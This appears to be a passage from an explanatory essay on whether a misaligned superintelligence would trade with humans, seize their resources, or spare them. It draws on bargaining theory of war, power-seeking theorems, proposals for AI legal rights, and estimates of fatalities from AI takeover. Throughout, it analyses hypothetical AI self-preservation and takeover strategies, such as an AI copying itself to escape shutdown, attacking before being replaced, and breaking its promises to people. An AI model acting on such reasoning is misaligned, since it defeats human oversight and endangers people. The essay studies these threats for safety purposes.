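| Value of what humans hold (W) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of trade (t) | 5 | 0.01 |
| Cost of seizure (c) | 20 | 0.1 |
| Most that humans can keep (t + c) | 25 | 0.11 |

People can keep up to a quarter of their resources in the first case, but only about a nine-hundredth in the second. Trade becomes less valuable as machines take over human work, and seizure becomes easier as the AI gets its own robots, factories or nanotechnology.

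An AI would accept a deal in both cases, but the second deal might leave people too little to survive. If feeding everyone takes resources worth 10 to the AI, only the first deal can leave enough. Even in that deal, 25 is the most that people could get, and an AI that bargained hard would leave them less.

W matters even though it isn't in the inequality, because people can't lose more than they have. If the AI in the second column had so little use for human resources that W was only 0.05, people could keep everything, even though they would be easy to overpower.

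The cost of seizure includes the chance of losing. If the AI wins with probability p and spends f on the fight, then

c = (1 − p) × W + f.

The 20 in the first column comes from a 90% chance of winning and a fight that costs 10. The 0.1 in the second comes from a 99.95% chance of winning and a cost of 0.05.

If an attempt failed, the AI could also lose everything it already has or expects to get. An AI that expected to collect all of the Sun's energy would lose more from a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent defeat than it would gain from the tiny share that reaches the Earth. This risk may strongly deter an attack, but leaving people alone is risky too, since they might switch the AI off or build a rival. If the AI thought that peace was more dangerous, c would be negative, and it might attack people even if it wanted nothing they owned.

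### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Political scientists use similar reasoning to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why countries fight when both could avoid the losses by agreeing beforehand to what the war would have decided. In his example, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

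More generally, suppose that side A wins with probability p, and that a war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A gets a share between

p − cA and p + cB.

The more the two sides would lose by fighting, the wider this range is. Fearon concludes that we can't explain a war just by saying that a country expected to gain more than it lost, because it would have gained even more from a settlement that gave it the same result without the fighting. An AI that expects to profit from seizure would also gain more from such a settlement.

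But a settlement could still leave the weaker side with too little to live on. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and fighting would use up resources worth 1% of the prize, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 98%. People could keep at most 2%, the same limit that the t + c inequality gives when trade is worth nothing.

Fearon's result also assumes that the sides can divide the prize however they like. They can divide land, but a population can't survive on a small fraction of the food it needs. In principle, two sides that couldn't split a prize could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction of fighting. Powell (2006), in "War as a Commitment Problem", argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of commitment. The lottery would work only if the loser honoured the result, and people who would die if they lost would have no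 reason to do so.

### When the sides disagree about who would win

If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would expect to make $80 by fighting, so no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds. Rational leaders can therefore disagree only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to hide it or lie about it.

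His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

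An AI could have the same difficulty. Suppose it had found a software flaw that would let it take over power stations. If it demonstrated the flaw to get a better deal, engineers would fix it. If it only claimed to have found such a flaw, people might not believe it, because a weak AI could make the same claim.

Suppose the stakes are 100 and a fight would cost each side 10. The AI knows it has a 90% chance of winning, so it wants at least 80. People think its chance is only 30%, so they expect to get 60 by fighting and want at least that much. The two demands add up to 140, which is more than the 100 at stake, so there is no deal. A superintelligence would probably judge human strength well, but a fight can start even if only one side is mistaken.

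### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even two sides that agree on their odds of winning a fight may be unable to trust each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. This weakens the hope that repeated trade would build trust between people and an AI.

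Peace can hold without a sheriff only if striking first gives a small enough advantage. Let pF be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks first, and pS its chance if people do. Some split will keep both sides from attacking if

pF − pS < cA + cB.

For example, an AI might win 90% of the time if it secretly copied itself to other computers before anyone acted, but only 40% of the time if people tried to shut it down first. Peace could then last only if the two sides' combined losses from a war would exceed half the value of what they were fighting over.

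Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage mostly makes war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept. Moving first could matter more with an AI than with an army, since people might shut down a data centre in minutes but never track down every copy of an AI that had escaped.

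Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law makes the problem worse. A company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will, and the police would take the company's side. An AI whose goals differ from the company's has no legal way to protect them. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Their payoffs are invented:

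| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

They note that only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is also an assumption. If a fight were likely to ruin whoever started it, attacking would no longer be the best choice.

### What if the AI will be stronger later?

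Even if an AI that is growing stronger sincerely offers people a good deal today, it will be able to demand better terms for itself once it no longer needs or fears them. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they can still win.

An invented example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose that human resources produce 100 a year, and that people value each year 5% less than the one before. Their whole future is then worth 2,000. An AI has a 20% chance of beating them now, but next year it will be able to take everything. The most it can offer is to leave them alone this year, which is worth 100. If they fight now, they have an 80% chance of keeping their future, which is worth 1,600 before subtracting the damage from the war. So they would do better to fight unless the damage came to more than 1,500, three-quarters of the value of their whole future.

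In Fearon's version, a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade. He thinks this helps explain why Germany's leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later.

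Concessions can weaken a side's position in later bargaining if they add to the other side's power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Giving an AI data centres and chip factories would be a concession of this kind. It might prevent conflict for a year, but would reduce what people could keep the next year.

The AI could also be the side that expects to lose power. Companies regularly replace their models, and a model that expected a stronger successor with different goals might decide to act before it was replaced. Shifting power can therefore give either side a reason to attack first, and each may know that the other has one.

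*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's theory to argue that one country might attack another to keep it from building superintelligence first.

Fearon mentions that the rising side could solve this problem by giving up some of its new strength. An AI could, for example, leave people in control of its electricity. In theory, it could also let people inspect its program to confirm that it would keep its word, which no government can do. But nobody can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its inner workings, and an AI much cleverer than its inspectors might be able to fool them.

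### What does the formal model of seizure prove?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument about resources into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, and some of its actions produce resources that it can spend in other regions. The agent scores each region by how that region ends up, and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to any region whose score is the same for every outcome.

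Suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. According to the main theorem, every optimal plan includes extracting resources from that region if three conditions hold:

1. The agent has a way to extract resources there that pays for itself, as solar panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them.
2. It can spare whatever it needs to get started.
3. With the extra resources, it can achieve a better result elsewhere than it ever could without them.

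The proof starts from the third condition, under which a plan that leaves the human region alone gives a worse result elsewhere than one that uses it. Since the agent is indifferent to the human region, nothing that happens there can make up the difference. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Such an agent will still extract resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could add to its score.

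People can therefore rely on the agent to leave them alone only if extracting their resources yields no net gain, if it has no use for those resources, or if it cares enough about their region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that caring may not be enough. In their toy universe, each region is a string of ones and zeros. The agent wants ones, and it can burn a digit to get the energy to change another. If it is indifferent to the human region, it burns almost everything there, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere to change. If it cares about the region, it turns the digits into ones or burns them. Either way, it doesn't leave the region as people would want it.

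The theorems are sound, but they don't determine whether the agent will trade or use force. Buying grain from farmers would give the agent new resources, as would burning their fields, so both count as extraction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent will trade only as long as trade brings in more than force, which restates premise 4 without showing that force would bring in more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also leaves out much of c. Every action has a guaranteed result, and people appear only as part of how a region responds. The agent can spend resources on overcoming them, but it never risks losing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple and that it deals only crudely with the agent's own destruction and with rivals of similar power.

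One argument that taking would be worthwhile uses Freitas's rough figures for a square metre of land, which gets about 10⁷ joules a day from sunlight and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter. Rounding to powers of ten may explain why the ratio Soares later recalled was too high. Even if the land is well worth having, these figures don't show how much an AI would spend or lose in taking it from people who resist.

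Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists the model among several recent attempts to prove that AIs are likely to seek power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the general claim but says it may be of limited use for prediction. That is a fair verdict on this model too. The model shows that indifference alone would not make an AI leave people alone, but whether such an AI would trade or seize still depends on t and c.

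### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would raise t in the inequality by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it if either side broke it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI supplies a cure for a disease in return for computing time. Both sides would gain a little from each contract, and over many years the gains could exceed anything either could win by force.

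They are less hopeful about giving AIs only a right not to be switched off. Such a right would benefit an AI only by making its owner worse off, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it when the burden became too great. Contracts benefit both sides, so both have a reason to keep the system going. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

Once trade is valuable enough, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would prefer peace if it expected peace, but would want to attack if it expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help each side know what to expect. Fearon is even more optimistic about such games, and says two countries should easily be able to solve them by talking.

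Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AIs every right that people have. They would withhold the right to self-improvement because it could shift the balance of power suddenly, the same problem that a rising country poses. They would also withhold broad privacy rights, which would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength, and the right of AIs to copy themselves freely.

The proposal is for AIs of "moderate" power, which are strong enough to be dangerous but could still lose a fight. If the first candidates for rights are much stronger than that, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful for this to be true. It would need to win while losing and risking almost nothing, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy their own factories and crops out of spite.

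This makes the danger sound more remote than it is. Seizure only has to cost little enough that t + c is less than what people need to live on; it doesn't have to be almost free. The threat to destroy everything would also weaken over time. An AI that depended on existing power stations and chip factories would have to take it seriously, but people can't destroy sunlight, and an AI can put solar panels on a field even if people have burned the crops.

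Salib and Goldstein agree with Noah Smith that an AI short of energy might do best to let people starve. But they argue that a more powerful AI might solve the shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. Fusion would not remove the waste heat that comes from using more energy, so an AI that kept growing on Earth could still make the planet uninhabitable.

### Would AIs respect property for their own sake?

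In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law To Values", the economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live peacefully among far more capable robots even if they had nothing to sell. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they should look for a place where people obey the law and respect property, and needn't worry much about whether the locals share their values. If robots used the same law with people as among themselves, Hanson argued, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

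The economic reason for optimism is that AIs with different goals would need property rights too. Without them, each AI would have to guard its chips and power stations against the others. If the AIs let the strongest among them rob people, the weaker ones might fear being robbed next.

The obvious objection is that AIs could keep the law among themselves and exclude humans from it. This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal once human work has lost its value, because the AIs would then lose nothing by refusing to trade with people. It is less of a problem for Hanson's argument, which depends on whether the AIs could rob people without making their own property less safe.

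Whether AIs would gain more by taking than by bargaining depends partly on how much humans own. If humans owned 0.1% of all wealth and the AIs took it and shared it equally, each AI would become about 0.1% richer. An AI would do better to leave humans alone if robbing them raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one in a thousand. But if humans owned 90% of all wealth, taking it would make the AIs ten times as rich, and few would refuse for fear of setting a precedent. The law would therefore protect people least at the beginning, when they owned nearly everything, and most after they had become a small part of the economy.

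The precedent might also not worry AIs much. A rule that let AIs rob only humans would be clear, and it would never apply to an AI. They would have more reason to worry about a rule that let them rob anyone too weak to resist, since every AI could expect newer models to overtake it. Whether AIs would protect people to protect themselves therefore depends on which rule they thought they were setting.

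AIs with the same goals would have even less need for a law that covered people. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system, if they had identical goals and could coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. They wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. So Hanson's argument is strongest when there are many AIs that want different things and distrust one another, and it has almost no force if one system is far ahead of the rest.

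### The Cherokee and the Greenlanders

Colonial history shows that a society can enforce property law carefully among its own members and still exclude outsiders from its protection. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled that private buyers could not get valid title to land directly from Native Americans. The Court held that Native Americans had only a right to occupy their land, and that they could give up this right only to the government.

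The Cherokee had traded with British colonists since before 1700, mostly exchanging deerskins for cloth, tools and guns. Britain also wanted them as allies against France and Spain. By the 1820s, deer were scarce and France and Spain had left the region, so the Cherokee had much less to offer. Their land had become more valuable as cotton farming spread, and prospectors found gold there at the end of the decade.

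The Cherokee had a written constitution and knew how to use the courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia still gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and the winners received legal titles. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that exchanged the remaining land for $5 million and territory in the west, although most of the nation rejected it. In 1838, soldiers forced out about 16,000 people, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

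In the model's terms, W had risen while t and c had fallen. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied a similar model to relations between settlers and Native Americans in "Raid or Trade?" (1994). They argued that settlers were more willing to negotiate when they had to do the fighting themselves, and that a permanent army encouraged seizure by passing much of the cost on to others. An AI that used expendable robots would have a similar advantage.

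In Greenland, Denmark kept trading with the Inuit rather than turning to general seizure. It began to colonise the island in 1721, and a state company ran a trading monopoly there from 1776 until 1950. The Inuit could not have defeated the Danish navy, but they could hunt seals and whales in conditions that few Danes could endure, and the company wanted the oil and skins. Danish farmers had little use for the land. Greenland's people are still mostly Inuit and have governed most of their own affairs since 2009.

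The Greenlanders kept their land because Denmark would have gained very little by seizing it and would have lost the trade. This is encouraging for people who might one day live beside an AI with far better resources in space, but the Greenlanders' land was safe only while nobody stronger had a better use for it. In 1953, the Danish authorities made more than a hundred Inuit leave their homes at a few days' notice so that an American air base at Thule could expand.

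## Even if taking were cheaper, might an AI spare humans?

An AI that could profitably take everything might still leave people alive if it cared about them slightly, or if somebody else offered it something in return. Sparing humanity would use so little of a mature superintelligence's resources that a very weak reason could be enough. Researchers disagree about whether it would have such a reason, and about whether the beings it preserved would still be us.

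### How strong would the preference have to be?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023, in comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI might spare humans if it cared about them even slightly. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from building its industry sooner, since the fastest way to build it would wreck the places where people live. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

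An expanding civilisation would lose very little by waiting a month. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one part in 5 billion of what such a civilisation could get, so a month's delay would lose it one part in 60 billion.

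In the earlier model, people could keep resources worth up to t + c to the AI, the value of their trade plus the cost of seizure. A preference for their survival adds a third term:

h ≤ t + c + v,

where v is what human survival is worth to the AI, including anything others would pay for it. Once trade is worthless and seizure is easy, only v protects people.

Christiano points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on goals they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would give more than that to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

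But a tiny share of the universe is still an enormous amount of resources, and the AI's concern for humans might not grow with its wealth. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would cancel out the points from 8 million stars, so the commenter thought the AI would slow its expansion to spare them. By Ord's estimate, though, if each galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose 8 million stars in only 14 minutes of delay. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as about three stars.

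Christiano's argument therefore works best for an AI that sets aside a small share of its resources for minor concerns, as people tend to do. An AI that valued lives at a fixed number of stars might care about people enough to give up a solar system for them, yet still be unwilling to wait a month.

### Would training on human data make an AI care?

Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care slightly about humans, because preferences form in messy ways. People would have created the AI and dealt with it, and there are many ways it could come to care a little about their civilisation. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

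Soares had already written in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He meant concern that would last after the AI had become as capable as possible and thought its values through. A reader asked why today's language models, which seem to care about people, aren't evidence against this. Soares answered that a model can learn to predict how a caring person sounds without caring in the same way. Even if it did care about something similar, he expected its goals to diverge from ours once it could pursue them to extremes.

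Chatbots' behaviour is still some evidence for Christiano's view, since it shows that training can make a system act considerately in ordinary situations. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that has rewritten its own goals. Training could also make an AI want to treat people in ways we would hate. Redwood Research thinks there is a small chance that an AI would actively want to kill people or change them against their will, partly because humans feature so heavily in its training.

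In the comments, Soares conceded more than his post suggests, calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved copy, which he would still count as killing them. He compared this to humans who preserve nature but redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

Whether an AI with slight concern for humans would replace them depends on what it cares about. If it wants the world to contain cheerful, humanlike beings, it could probably design some that were more cheerful than we are and needed fewer resources. If it objects to killing people who already exist, creating new ones would not address that objection. Another commenter on Soares's post thought that training on human culture would probably produce respect for others' boundaries. An AI with this attitude might see no reason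 to create humans but would leave existing ones alone.

Greenblatt has similarly argued that even people who judge actions mostly by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This shows that concern about one's own actions can be common among intelligent beings, but the evidence comes only from humans.

### Where do Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree?

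Yudkowsky argues that wealth doesn't make anyone spend money on a goal they don't have. His essay compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of a billionaire's fortune. The billionaire could easily spend that sum "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says almost everything depends on that condition. Even if the billionaire spent $77 each on random things until he ran out of money, he would fund fewer than 3 billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would be very unlikely to fund any particular one (MIRI).

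Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely it is that v is greater than zero, not about how many resources sparing humans would take. Yudkowsky's figure for Earth's share of the sunlight falls within Christiano's range, and Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep us alive could do so with a very small share of its resources.

Yudkowsky treats human survival as one goal among a vast number that an AI could have. Christiano thinks it is much more likely than a random goal, because people build the AI, train it on their writing and are the first other agents it deals with. Suppose an AI ends up with a jumble of 100 independent goals, which Yudkowsky considers possible. The chance that at least one includes human survival is 63% if each has a 1% chance of including it, but only 0.01% if each has a one-in-a-million chance. A jumble of goals therefore helps people only if each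 goal's chance of including their survival isn't tiny.

Soares and Christiano can both be right, because Soares's post is explicitly about an AI that is truly indifferent. He defends what follows from premise 1, while Christiano doubts the premise itself.

### Why can't people just make a deal?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them in return for payment. For example, its makers could keep it locked up and release it only if it promised them a share of the universe. Soares argued in a 2022 essay that this wouldn't work, even if the AI couldn't break out or manipulate them.

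Suppose the makers think there is a 50% chance that the AI will keep a promise to hand over half the universe. They expect to get a quarter of it, so they release the AI. But they would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, and it would have kept the whole universe instead of half. The AI has a reason to be honest only if its makers can tell an honest AI from a dishonest one and would release only the honest one. Soares thinks anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could probably build one that helped people without a bargain.

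*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. The payment would have to come from somebody the AI couldn't cheat.

### Payment by aliens

One possible buyer is an alien civilisation. An AI that expanded through space might eventually meet aliens who cared about the species that created it and would pay to have humans back. The AI could prepare by scanning human brains before destroying them, then storing the scans. Aliens who bought the scans could give the people in them somewhere to live.

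Soares finds this plausible. One reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want us in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens and only some of them need to care. But Soares won't call it trading with the AI, because in his view people would have lost everything and would then be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers.

The commenter on Greenblatt's essay raised a different problem, that kind aliens might prefer to spend the same resources on creating a trillion happy beings of their own. They would spend them on saving us only if they regretted the loss of humanity in a way that no number of other happy beings could make up for. The commenter put the chance that trade with aliens would save us at 5–10%, and the chance that a preference the AI acquired in training would do so at about 1%.

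### Payment by simulators

The most detailed proposal comes from Matolcsi. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later called it "anthropic capture". It needs humanity, or a civilisation like it, to succeed somewhere in building a superintelligence that shares its goals. Matolcsi's plan has four steps:

1. The successful civilisation simulates many worlds that are about to build a superintelligence, in enough detail to fool a young AI.
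2. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does.
3. If it leaves people free and permanently changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code, it gets no planets and at best a computer to live on.

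An AI that has just taken over the real world can't tell which situation it is in. Let q be the chance that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and earns it ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare them when

10q > 1 − q,

which means that q has to be more than one in 11. Once the AI has changed its code, it can go on to conquer the rest of the universe, but it can't go back on its commitment to the people on Earth.

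One of Soares's objections to schemes of this kind, in a 2022 essay, was that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation we could run. That is true of simulations run by people today. But Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, and they would only have to fool an AI that hadn't yet had time to build anything much smarter than itself.

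Soares also argued that a well-designed agent ignores threats, since giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten to torture the AI. But his plan offers a reward, and an AI that turns it down can still keep running.

It is harder to explain why the simulators would reward kindness to humans. As Soares says, they could just as well reward an AI for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the people most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history are Earth's own descendants, who would have an obvious reason to care what happened to humans. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because an AI that had taken over and prospered might also simulate its own past, and it might want something else.

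### Could the survivors afford it?

Soares's strongest objection is that successful civilisations may be too rare to offer AIs enough in exchange for sparing the failed ones. He frames it in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches. When people give humanity a 20% chance of success, the outcome may already be nearly certain without their knowing which way it will go, so humanity need not succeed in 20% of the branches starting from today. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, it happens in only about one branch in 4 × 10²².

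If an AI has to give up one planet to spare Earth, each successful world must promise at least one planet for every failed world it wants to save. The total is the same whether it runs a few simulations with large rewards or many with small ones. If one world in a million succeeds, it must promise about a million planets, which is trivial for a civilisation with 15 billion galaxies. If success is as unlikely as winning 75 coin flips in a row, it must promise about 25 planets for every star it could reach, which is more than it would have.

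Matolcsi replies that a world that split from ours 200 years ago would also do, as long as it was similar enough for its people to have had the same idea. This makes a success rate of one in 4 × 10²² much less believable. However, the argument also depends on the AI accepting that people with a different history would give up resources to save us.

The people running the simulations might not want to give planets to simulated AIs, because they could fill those planets with happy lives instead. Soares suspects they would prefer to keep the planets. Matolcsi thinks at least a few people would give some away, and promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. He published the plan partly so that future AIs would read it and take it as evidence that such simulations exist.

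He also lists ways it could fail. The AI might not take the idea of a simulation seriously, or might want something so horrible that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets. It might also kill billions of people while taking over, if that made it more likely to win the real universe.

### Deals between worlds that never meet

Some researchers think the simulations are unnecessary. In what they call acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and each helps only if it expects the other to help in return. For example, survivors in another branch could make some paperclips because they predict that a paperclip-making AI in our branch would spare the humans here.

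Matolcsi thinks this is basically the same bargain as his own, but that simulations make it easier to think about clearly. Simulations also avoid one of Soares's objections, that survivors would have to guess whether AIs in other branches wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. Survivors who simulated an AI could see what it wanted.

Christiano mentions a related idea in which an agent takes its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If it is kind to those weaker than itself, it can expect more kindness from others. He thinks arguments like this are quite strong when the agent gives up so little by being kind. Soares said the idea had always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him when he looked at it closely, though he admitted he hadn't yet written out why.

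Chakrabarti (2025) collects many of these reasons in a letter to future AIs, in the hope that it will end up in their training data. The letter updates one from 2023. Some of the reasons don't depend on anyone else rewarding the AI. For example, an AI will know far more later than it does when it takes over, so it might regret destroying something that would be hard to recreate. This is one of the better arguments, because it applies to an AI with almost any goal. But the AI could avoid that regret by keeping information about people, without leaving them alive.

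### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if AIs whose goals conflict with their developers' seize effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they are useful because he separates the causes:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
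|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% chance that most people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

Greenblatt's estimate of whether people would survive industrial growth depends mostly on whether the AIs have at least a small motive to keep them alive. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they do, from their own preferences or from outside payment. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient, racing one another, or never get round to such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people survive. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care a lot, or might not want to grow so fast.

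The commenter on his essay put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare humans at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% in Greenblatt's calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25% to nearly 90%. Almost all of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from their estimates of how likely this motive is, which nobody knows how to measure.

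A slight preference for sparing people protects them much less during the takeover, because killing them might improve the AI's chance of winning everything. Christiano estimated around a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which one that moved a few days faster could get a much larger share of the universe. He also worried that weak AIs might kill people to win, or that AIs might kill them out of dislike or haste. He considered all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

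In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes between these extremes. People would fight back if an expanding industry started killing them, so Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He expects about 89% of people to die on average if AIs take over. His point about resistance is good for slow routes to power, in which people could see the industry expanding, but it matters less if the AIs have disarmed everyone first.

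Estimates can also shift a lot without any new experiment. In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later revised it to about 20%. These numbers are best read as summaries of what each person finds plausible.

### What counts as being spared?

Keeping some people alive is cheaper than keeping the Earth as it is. Greenblatt gives rough costs for several kinds of survival, as shares of everything the AIs could eventually use:

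| What the AI preserves | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Earth, in a liveable state | Probably less than a billionth |
| People in shelters, after it has boiled the oceans | Less than preserving the Earth |
| People as running computer copies of their minds | Perhaps a trillionth |

Storing scans that nobody runs would presumably take even fewer resources, as would keeping a few thousand people in a reserve. An AI that has only a weak preference for human survival, or that expects to sell us to aliens, might choose whichever option required the fewest.

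Someone paying for our survival could try to prevent this by offering more for better treatment. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left everyone alone, reduce that reward for each person it killed, and give only two planets for keeping a small population or running copies of everyone's minds. Since the Earth is just one planet, the larger reward would usually be worth earning.

These distinctions also affect the forecasts, because two people could expect the same future and report very different chances of extinction. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if the AI copies their minds into a computer with their consent. Soares counts people as dead if the AI replaces them with an improved version, and he doubts that any plausible future after a takeover would avoid something he would call death.

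One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that most people care more about whether their families live than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will die would therefore be misleading, the participant argued, if humanity is more likely to survive with a tiny share of the universe. Soares replied that he thought this outcome was unlikely too, and that the possibility of an exotic afterlife shouldn't stop anyone from warning of a deadly danger.

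Those who are optimistic about human survival don't think a takeover would be acceptable. Greenblatt wrote that it would be "totally insane to depend on" an AI's slight kindness or on payment from elsewhere. Christiano said he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, and not only about whether people literally die. People in a reserve could have long and comfortable lives, but they would have no say over anything outside it and couldn't stop the AI from closing it if its preferences changed.
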